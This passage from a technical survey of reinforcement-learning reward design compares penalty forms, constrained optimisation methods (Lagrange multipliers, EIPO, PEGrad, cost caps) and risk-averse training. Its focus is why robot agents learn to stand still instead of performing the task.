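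Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, used the same form for a robot that can switch between many gaits. They were concerned that the penalties might overwhelm the task reward, and that the robot would then abandon its task or end the episode. An earlier reward from the same laboratory shows how easily penalties can reach that size. In Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, perfect tracking of the commanded speed and turning earns 0.03 points per step, and a joint beyond its limit loses 0.2. That robot nevertheless learned to run at 3.9 metres per second, so a list of added terms can work too. (The team adapted its code from an open-source project whose reward it also followed closely, and it gradually widened the range of commanded speeds.)

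The multiplied form also changes how much the penalties matter as the robot improves. If $p$ is the task reward, $n$ the size of the penalties and $\beta$ the constant in the exponent, the reward is $p\,e^{-\beta n}$, and a small change in either quantity changes it by

$$dr = e^{-\beta n}\,(dp - \beta p\, dn)$$

The penalties therefore have an effective weight of $\beta p$ relative to the task reward $p$. With $\beta = 0.2$, that weight is 0.5 for a robot that earns 2.5 points from the task and 1.2 for one that earns 5.9. The penalties count for more as the task reward rises, much as they would under a schedule tied to progress.

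The right constant depends on the size of the penalties. Margolis and Agrawal give 0.02, but with that constant and their printed weights, a joint beyond its limit would reduce the reward by only 0.4 per cent. Their code may scale the terms differently. Anyone who reuses the formula should check how large the exponent becomes for typical movements before choosing a constant.

### The same step under three formulas

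Ji and colleagues' coefficients can be used to compare the additive, clipped and multiplied forms directly. Their two main task terms are $3\exp(-\text{speed error}^2)$ and $3\exp(-1.5 \times \text{turning error}^2)$. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second. A clumsy walker walks at 0.3 metres per second and turns at 1 radian per second, while a good walker walks at 0.9 metres per second and turns at 0.1 radians per second.

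The penalty totals in the table are made up, but they fit the published weights. For example, if each of the 12 joints changes speed by 4 radians per second from one step to the next, that change alone subtracts 3.8 points. The comparison leaves out a small term for the timing of the steps.

| | Clumsy walker | Good walker | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 2.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Penalties | 12 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
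| **Additive** | −9.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| **Clipped** | 0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| **Multiplied** | 0.23 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The additive form gives the clumsy walker a strong incentive to fall. The 10-point termination penalty is only slightly more than the walker loses in a single step, so falling now loses fewer points than taking two more equally clumsy steps. Clipping and multiplying both remove that incentive.

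None of the forms rewards clumsy walking more than standing still. The stationary robot gets the full reward for not turning and about a third of the reward for speed, so its task reward is higher than the clumsy walker's even before penalties. Standing still can also be the best policy overall when penalties are multiplied. If the good walker's penalties rose above about 2 points, standing still would score higher than its gait under all three forms.

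The result changes if standing still earns nothing from the task. Suppose the two task terms are replaced by 6 points for each metre per second of forward speed:

| | Clumsy walker | Good walker | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.8 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Penalties | 12 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| **Additive** | −10.2 | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| **Clipped** | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| **Multiplied** | 0.16 | 4.0 | 0 |

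The clumsy walker now scores higher than the stationary robot with the multiplied form, the same with clipping, and far lower with the additive form. CaRL's penalty factors work for the same reason.

Ji and colleagues' termination penalty could easily cancel this advantage of 0.16 points. A clumsy walker that fell after 20 such steps would earn about 3 points and lose 10, while a stationary robot would lose nothing. So a designer who wants beginners to attempt the task must also keep the termination penalty small.

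Ji and colleagues' robot learned to run at up to 3.75 metres per second, even though their reward is positive for a stationary robot. Other parts of the training probably helped. Many episodes began with the robot already moving and in an awkward pose. The top commanded speed also rose gradually from 1 to 3.5 metres per second, and at 3.5 a stationary robot gets almost no reward from the speed term. The multiplied form can therefore work, but it is unclear from this result how much it contributed.

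### Making stillness worth less

A stricter tracking reward gives less credit for standing still. As printed, the speed term in *FT-WBC* is $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.0625)$. At a commanded speed of half a metre per second, a stationary robot gets 2 per cent of the maximum, compared with 37 per cent under the ANYmal reward described earlier. But a policy early in training that walks at the wrong speed also gets very little, so a stricter term can make it harder to start learning to walk.

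Survival can also require movement. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a survival term, which is 0 or 1, by a factor between 0 and 1 that rewards low energy use and torque. The episode ends if the robot's centre of mass strays too far from a reference path. If that path moves forward, a robot that stands still soon falls behind it and loses all further reward.

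Dividing by effort is riskier. An example in the LeggedGym-Ex guide divides forward speed by power plus 0.01, so a motionless robot scores 0. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second on 80 watts scores 0.0125, but one that drifts forward at 1 centimetre per second without using its motors scores 1, 80 times as much. If this were the only reward term, the best policy could be to barely move.

### Which form to use

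An additive reward is the most informative because it ranks every pair of behaviours and keeps the designer's chosen trade-off between progress and effort. It suits robots that start with some skill, or training that begins with small penalties. A modest survival bonus helps if the robot keeps ending episodes early and balancing is hard to learn, but if the robot already balances easily, the bonus mainly rewards it for standing.

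Clipping suits training when early penalties are sometimes huge but the total reward is still above zero on many steps. Multiplying is better if the total would be negative on most early steps, provided the task reward is close to zero for a robot that does nothing. Neither is a good way to prevent rare, damaging events, because both limit the loss from a single step to that step's task reward.

Recent projects use several of these methods. LeggedGym-Ex clips by default, while mjlab's *Rewards*, the documentation of another robot-training library, describes a plain weighted sum with an optional survival bonus and termination penalty. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) also uses a weighted sum, with 14 terms for ANYmal and 16 for a humanoid, including one that counts early terminations. It adds a penalty on joint movement while standing in a second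 stage of training, after the robots have learned to walk, so that the penalty can't interfere with that learning. The forward-speed bonus in *Light-Loco-Parkour* suits a robot that can't measure its position and so can't earn a reward for getting closer to a goal.

Libraries also differ in how they scale rewards, which can upset the balance between falling and standing. By default, mjlab multiplies every term by the length of a time step, so a term that applies at every step, such as the survival bonus, adds up to the same total per second at 50 control steps per second as at 200. A termination penalty applies only once, so it shrinks when the steps get shorter. With a weight of −100, it subtracts 2 points at 50 steps per second but only 0.5 at 200. If the survival bonus has a weight of 1, the penalty equals two seconds of bonus at 50 steps per second and half a second at 200. A designer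 who changes the control rate has to adjust the termination weight to keep the same balance.

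## Constraints and gradient methods that put the task before the cost

A penalty weight sets an exchange rate between the task and its costs. At a bad rate, the agent scores higher by giving up progress to save effort. Some training methods avoid a fixed rate. The designer requires a certain level of task performance, and the algorithm looks for the cheapest policy that reaches it:

$$\min_\pi\, C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J_{\min}$$

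Here $J$ is the expected return from the task alone, $C$ is the expected cost and $J_{\min}$ is the floor on $J$. If the floor is above the task reward that a stationary robot earns, standing still violates the constraint, even if it has the lowest cost. It therefore can't be the global optimum as long as some policy can reach the floor.

### A floor on the task reward

Bohez and colleagues trained simulated robots this way. A beginner always falls short of the floor, so the algorithm can't simply reject every policy below it. They combine the two goals in one score instead:

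$$\frac{\lambda\,(J(\pi) - J_{\min}) - C(\pi)}{\lambda + 1}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm adjusts during training. It rises while the task return is below the floor and falls once the return is above it. Without the division by $\lambda + 1$, the score would grow with $\lambda$ and make training unstable. At $\lambda = 99$ the task has 99 per cent of the weight, and at $\lambda = 1$ it has half.

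The multiplier starts at its maximum, so the robot first learns the task almost as if effort were not penalized. A hand-set schedule has a similar effect, but with the multiplier, the effort penalty gains weight only once the robot performs well enough.

The team compared this with two alternatives on three standard simulated tasks. One alternative used the task reward alone, and the other used the tasks' original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for low effort. The floor was 0.9 out of a possible 1 point per step. The table gives the average task reward and control cost over whole episodes:

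| Task | With a floor | Task reward alone | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 0.891, cost 0.30 | 0.885, cost 1.92 | 0.895, cost 0.73 |
| Humanoid standing | 0.961, cost 5.6 | 0.964, cost 37.2 | 0.952, cost 27.5 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.869, cost 21.6 | 0.953, cost 26.8 | 0.957, cost 29.6 |

The standing humanoid's control cost was 80 per cent lower than with the original reward, for about the same task reward. The walking humanoid saved effort by slowing down until its reward was close to the floor. (Its average is below 0.9 because each episode starts with a balancing phase. Over the second half of the episode it was 0.903.)

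A harder test used a simulated Minitaur on rough ground, with forward speed as the task reward and motor power as the main cost. The comparison runs subtracted the power times a fixed weight. Except in the last row, they gave no extra reward for exceeding the target speed. Each entry gives the average speed in metres per second and the average cost in watts:

| Target speed | Weight 0.003 | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0003 | Weight 0.0001 | With a floor |
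|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00, 36 W | 0.09, 104 W | 0.17, 112 W | 0.20, 245 W | 0.11, 127 W |
| 0.3 | 0.00, 50 W | 0.36, 155 W | 0.46, 213 W | 0.54, 430 W | 0.34, 90 W |
| 0.5 | 0.00, 61 W | 0.63, 251 W | 0.63, 333 W | 0.76, 808 W | 0.55, 143 W |
| No limit | 0.00, 55 W | 1.25, 775 W | 1.24, 1,557 W | 1.24, 1,656 W | – |

The robot stood still at the largest weight, whatever the target. When the rewarded speed had no limit, the robot either stood still or ran to the end of the course, and none of the tested weights produced a moderate speed.

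These figures also help to show what kind of optimum standing still was. At a target of 0.5, the gait learned with a floor would earn about 0.5 − 0.003 × 143 = 0.07 points per step under the largest weight, while standing earned −0.003 × 61 = −0.18. A better policy existed, so the stationary robot was in a local optimum. At a target of 0.1, standing earned −0.11 and the gait learned with a floor would earn −0.28. None of the other gaits in that row would beat standing either, so there it may have been the global optimum. (This assumes that the weight multiplies the cost in watts, as the reported units suggest.)

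With one multiplier for the whole task, the robot alternated between moving too slowly and too fast. Bohez and colleagues therefore had the critic learn a separate multiplier for each situation, which kept the speed closer to the target. They also trained single policies to follow a range of target speeds. With a fixed penalty weight of 0.001, a policy matched a target of 0.1 metres per second but fell 0.1 short of a target of 0.5. With a floor on speed instead of a fixed weight, a single policy met both targets.

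### Taking the floor from a second policy

Bohez and colleagues had to choose a floor, but a designer may not know how well a robot can do. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (2024), train a reference policy on the task alone and require the main policy to match it:

$$\min_\pi\, F(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi')$$

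EIPO trains a main policy $\pi$ to maximise $\alpha J(\pi) - F(\pi)$, where $J$ is the task objective and $F$ is energy use. The multiplier $\alpha$ gives the task more weight when the main policy falls behind a reference policy $\pi'$ and less when it is ahead. EIPO has to collect experience with both policies.

The team compared it with ordinary PPO on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They ran PPO with nine fixed energy weights: 0, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. They trained three runs per setting.

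On flat ground, the robot had to match or exceed a commanded speed of up to 1 metre per second. EIPO earned more task reward than PPO at every weight and every speed. PPO with a weight of 0.005 used less energy than EIPO at low speeds and about the same at higher speeds.

On ground with bumps of up to 15 centimetres, EIPO matched PPO at low speeds and outperformed it at 0.4 metres per second and above. It also used less energy per metre than PPO with its best energy-penalty weight. PPO did poorly on this ground without an energy penalty, so some penalty improved task performance. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have improved exploration or made it easier to learn which actions had helped.

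The improvement may also have come partly from a larger survival bonus, which strengthens the incentive to stay upright. The bonus is part of the energy term, so it grows with the energy weight. At a weight of zero there is no bonus. At 0.005 it is worth 1 point per step, nearly as much as the 1.15 points for perfect tracking on rough ground.

In a third task, the robot had to run as fast as possible. EIPO peaked at 2.86 metres per second, PPO without an energy term at 2.12, and PPO with each of the eight nonzero energy weights at between 1.37 and 1.64. Even the smallest weight, 0.0001, reduced the peak to 1.55. On the real robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the run ended, while a PPO policy with a weight of 0.01 reached about 1.5. The team judged the PPO policies without an energy term too unsafe to run on the real robot.

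In practice the main policy can beat the reference, although in theory the reference has the best possible task score. The reference also learns by trial and error from the task reward, and PPO trained on that reward alone stopped at 2.12. The floor is therefore the task score the reference has reached so far. The method still leaves some choices to the team, which started from a weight of 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 for the other two tasks.

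### Removing the conflict from each update

A floor controls how much weight the cost gets. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) instead controls the direction in which the cost can push the policy. Its method, PEGrad, uses two critics, one for the task and one for energy. At each update it calculates two gradients, or lists of how much to change each number in the network, one to increase task reward and one to reduce energy use.

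PEGrad removes from the energy gradient $g_E$ the part that lies along the task gradient $g_R$:

$$g_\perp = g_E - \frac{g_R \cdot g_E}{g_R \cdot g_R}\, g_R$$

The remaining component, $g_\perp$, is perpendicular to the task gradient, $g_R$, so a small step along it leaves the task score almost unchanged. If $g_\perp$ is longer than $g_R$, PEGrad shortens it to the same length. It then adds the two.

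Suppose a policy has only two adjustable numbers, with $g_R = (2, 1)$ for the task and $g_E = (-4, 3)$ for saving energy. Their dot product is −8 + 3 = −5, so the two goals conflict. Since $g_R \cdot g_R = 5$, the projection gives (−4, 3) + (2, 1) = (−2, 4). This is twice as long as the task gradient, so PEGrad halves it to (−1, 2). The dot product of an update with each gradient then estimates its effect:

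| Update | Direction | Task improvement | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | (2, 1) | 5 | −5 |
| Both gradients added | (−2, 4) | 0 | 20 |
| PEGrad | (1, 3) | 5 | 5 |

Simply adding the gradients saves the most energy but stops all progress on the task. PEGrad keeps the full task improvement and still saves some energy.

Peri and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks with four-legged and humanoid robots, using total motor torque as the measure of energy. On average, robots trained with the method used 64 per cent less energy than those given standard training, with similar task performance. Fixed weights on the energy penalty worked on some tasks and failed on others. A weight of 0.1 worked for a dog that had to walk, but with the same weight, a dog that had to run learned to crawl. With a weight of 0.01, the return on the running task was about the same as with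 no energy penalty.

A related method removes the shared part only when the two gradients conflict, and doesn't limit the length of the energy gradient. It earned almost no reward on all four humanoid tasks, because the robot fell over with hardly any motor effort. Peri and colleagues suspect that the missing limit caused this.

A real Unitree Go2 drew about 20 per cent less current while walking under a policy trained with PEGrad than under one trained with PPO and a hand-tuned torque penalty. It drew similar current under both policies while standing. However, PEGrad protects only what the task reward includes. One policy trained without any reward for natural-looking movement walked on two legs and dragged the others, which kept its total torque low.

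### Caps on cost

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually turns the problem around. It maximises the task reward and puts a cap $d$ on the cost:

$$\max_\pi\, J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

The multiplier now applies to the cost, so the agent maximises $J - \lambda C$. After each batch, the algorithm updates it by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\bigr)$$

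where $\eta$ is the step size. A parked car satisfies any cap on collisions, so the cap does nothing to rule out parking. Only the task reward favours driving, and the multiplier can temporarily overwhelm it.

Suppose the cap is 25 collisions per episode, the step size is 0.01 and a beginner has 75 collisions. The multiplier then rises by 0.5 at each update and reaches 20 after 40 updates. A competent policy that earned 30 points with 5 collisions would be well within the cap but would now score 30 − 20 × 5 = −70, while doing nothing scores 0. If the agent stops moving, the multiplier falls by 0.25 per update and takes 56 updates to reach 6, the value at which the competent policy breaks even. By then the agent may have stopped trying the actions it needs.

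With a cap of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because cost can't be negative. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, make this point and measured what happens under such a cap. They tested simulated robots that earn points for getting closer to a goal among hazards, so a robot that never moved would score about zero. The table gives the average reward and the share of episodes without any violation for some of the methods, over five runs:

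| Method | Point robot | Car robot |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11, 79% safe | 0.29, 75% safe |
| CPPO-PID | −2.3, 81% safe | −0.79, 69% safe |
| CPO | −1.5, 86% safe | −0.89, 82% safe |
| CUP | 7.2, 15% safe | 6.1, 15% safe |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4, 68% safe | 2.1, 66% safe |

TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier like the one above, made almost no progress. The negative scores suggest that some robots moved away from the goal, presumably to avoid hazards. CUP reached high rewards by ignoring safety in most episodes.

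Constrained policy optimization (CPO) does not use a gradually changing multiplier. Whenever the policy exceeds the cap, CPO ignores the task and reduces the cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues prove that this can permanently prevent an agent from learning. Their example resembles a room that the agent can enter or avoid. Inside, one action earns the reward and the other causes a violation. An untrained agent sometimes chooses wrongly, so entering more often would raise the cost, and CPO never makes entering more likely. An agent that entered half the time at the start would never enter more often than that, even though entering and choosing correctly causes no violation.

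SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the largest possible cost reduction (75 per cent in the main tests), so the update can also increase reward. In the room example, the agent can learn to choose correctly instead of only learning to stay out. In the table, SB-TRPO earned a useful level of reward, but about a third of episodes still included a violation.

A cap doesn't always keep a learner from doing the task. Bohez and colleagues had a real robot arm move a cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera 95 per cent of the time. Holding the cube still in view would have met the visibility requirement. For the first 200 training steps, the arm learned only to keep the cube visible. The multiplier then shifted until reaching the target had about 80 per cent of the weight, and the arm learned to do both. The reward for reaching rose smoothly as the cube approached the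 target, which probably helped, because even small movements could earn some reward.

### Keeping the multiplier under control

One precaution is to start with a small multiplier. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set a wattage cap on the thruster power of three simulated underwater vehicles. Their multiplier starts at its minimum and can't exceed a set maximum. Across twelve combinations of vehicle and task, power fell by 14 to 65 per cent compared with training on the task alone, and task performance clearly fell in only one.

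That exception was a vehicle with tilting propellers that had to hover in place. Its power fell from 1,908 to 751 watts, but its success rate also fell, from 71 to 56 per cent. A fixed bonus for small commands did much worse, with 18 per cent success and slightly higher power than no bonus. Wang and colleagues chose the cap, so they could have allowed this vehicle more power.

The maximum multiplier can also come from measurements. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents to adapt to new tasks from recent experience without changing their networks, tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The maximum is the largest value up to which the agent keeps more than 75 per cent of the return it earns with no penalty. This was 1 in a simple grid world, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simulated ant, so a maximum copied from another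 task could easily be far too high.

Other remedies change how the multiplier responds to violations. The basic update adds up past violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent can then alternate between breaking the limit and being too cautious. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses a PID controller, a standard tool from control engineering, which also responds to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. This reduces the swings, but CPPO-PID, a method of this kind, still scored below zero in the tests with a zero cap.

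The running total can also grow too quickly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, note that this happens when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. They replace the total $I$ with a weighted average of the excess cost $\delta$:

$$I \leftarrow I + w\,(\delta - I)$$

If the cost exceeds the limit by 50 for 40 updates in a row, the ordinary total reaches 2,000, while the average can't exceed 50. (Their printed algorithm keeps only positive differences, so there the average could never fall. The formula in the text doesn't have this problem.)

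*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) deals with a more abrupt kind of swing. If an algorithm calculates the best multiplier exactly at each step, it always gets one of the two extremes, because the formula is linear in $\lambda$. A policy slightly over the limit would get the largest possible penalty, while one slightly under it would get none. The paper's method uses a nonlinear formula that allows values in between.

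A designer can also relax the limit early in training. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that gives the agent an extra allowance for unsafe moves at first, then gradually returns to the real limit. They report better performance than the other methods they tested under the same final limit. This approach suits a simulator better than a real machine, because violations in a simulator are harmless.

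### Learning only from the worst episodes

Some designers worry more about rare disasters than the average result, so they train the agent to improve its worst episodes. A common measure is the conditional value at risk, the average return of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows that such an agent may never learn from its successes.

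The test maze has a short path and a long path to a goal worth 16 points. Each step subtracts 1 point, up to 32 points in total. In one episode in five, a guard on the short path deducts a random amount that averages 32 points.

With $\alpha$ = 5 per cent, doing nothing scores −32. The short path incurs only 6.4 points in charges on average, but about 76 in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. It therefore scores worse than doing nothing, at 16 − 76 = −60 even before subtracting the step penalties. The long path never scores below 16 − 32 = −16, so it is better than both.

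The standard algorithm didn't learn the long path. At each update it collected 400 episodes and learned only from the worst 20. At times, up to half the episodes took the long path successfully, but none of those were ever among the worst 20. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in any of the 20, and all scored exactly −32. The algorithm weights each episode by how far its return falls below the best return in this worst group. When the returns are identical, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

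Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. The agent gets no signal to improve, whereas under an effort penalty it is pushed towards doing nothing. Larger batches don't help, because the worst 5 per cent of episodes are still failures.

Their remedy starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones. At update $m$ of $M$, the algorithm uses the worst fraction

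$$\alpha' = \max\left(\alpha,\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\right)$$

In the maze, training runs for 250 updates, and this fraction falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 53 per cent at update 100 and 5 per cent at update 200. Used alone, this schedule taught the agent the short path, which has the better average. The team therefore made expensive guards more common in the training episodes and corrected for this in the updates. The agent learned the long path when this sampling was combined with the schedule. With the sampling alone, it still failed to learn from its successful episodes.

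The same combination worked, with $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, in a driving game where a car had to follow an erratic driver closely without colliding. The standard risk-averse agent stayed too far back and, even in the worst episodes, scored lower than an agent trained to maximise the average score. The full method improved the worst-case score by 28 per cent over the alternatives and avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained on the average had. It requires some control over the training conditions, such as how often the other driver brakes hard.

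In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure in a version of the maze with a cap on worst-case cost. When guards were rare enough, the agent took neither path. They attribute this to a critic that overestimated the cost of the long path, which the agent had hardly explored. Their method, which explores using the most favourable plausible estimates of reward and cost, found the long path.

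### When a floor or a projection doesn't help

If the floor on task reward is too low, doing nothing can be the best policy. The ANYmal reward described earlier gives a stationary robot 0.87 of 1.5 points per step when the commanded speed is half a metre per second. With a floor of 0.8, standing still would meet the requirement, and the algorithm would favour it for its low effort. The designer therefore has to measure a stationary robot's task reward and set the floor well above it.

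If the floor is too high, the multiplier stays at its maximum and the cost has almost no influence, so the rough, wasteful movements remain. A floor can also be reachable on average but not at every moment. Bohez and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that has to swing up before it can balance, and suggest a floor that depends on the situation. When their Minitaur robot, trained on targets up to 0.5 metres per second, was given a target of 0.6, it fell slightly short and its power use more than doubled, from 361 to 774 watts.

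With a reference policy, the designer doesn't have to guess the floor, but the reference policy has to learn the task first. If it never finds the reward, the main policy can match its score by doing nothing.

PEGrad depends on a useful task gradient. If the task gradient is almost zero, the limit on the energy gradient's length shrinks the energy gradient too. The energy penalty then doesn't push the robot into standing still, but the robot doesn't learn to move either.

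A task gradient that is random noise is worse. It has some length, so the limit lets the energy gradient through, but its direction carries no information about the task. In a network with $n$ parameters, removing the energy gradient's component along a random direction reduces its squared length by only about $1/n$ on average, or 0.01% with 10,000 parameters. Over 100 updates, random steps of length 1 largely cancel and move the policy about 10 units, while energy steps of the same length that all point the same way move it 100. The policy would drift towards doing nothing, much as it would under an ordinary penalty.

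Peri and colleagues trained their simulated robots with soft actor-critic, which includes a reward for varied actions in the task gradient, so the projection also protects exploration to some extent. If the task reward is very hard to find, though, the designer still has to help the robot find it, for example with demonstrations, easier starting positions or an exploration bonus.
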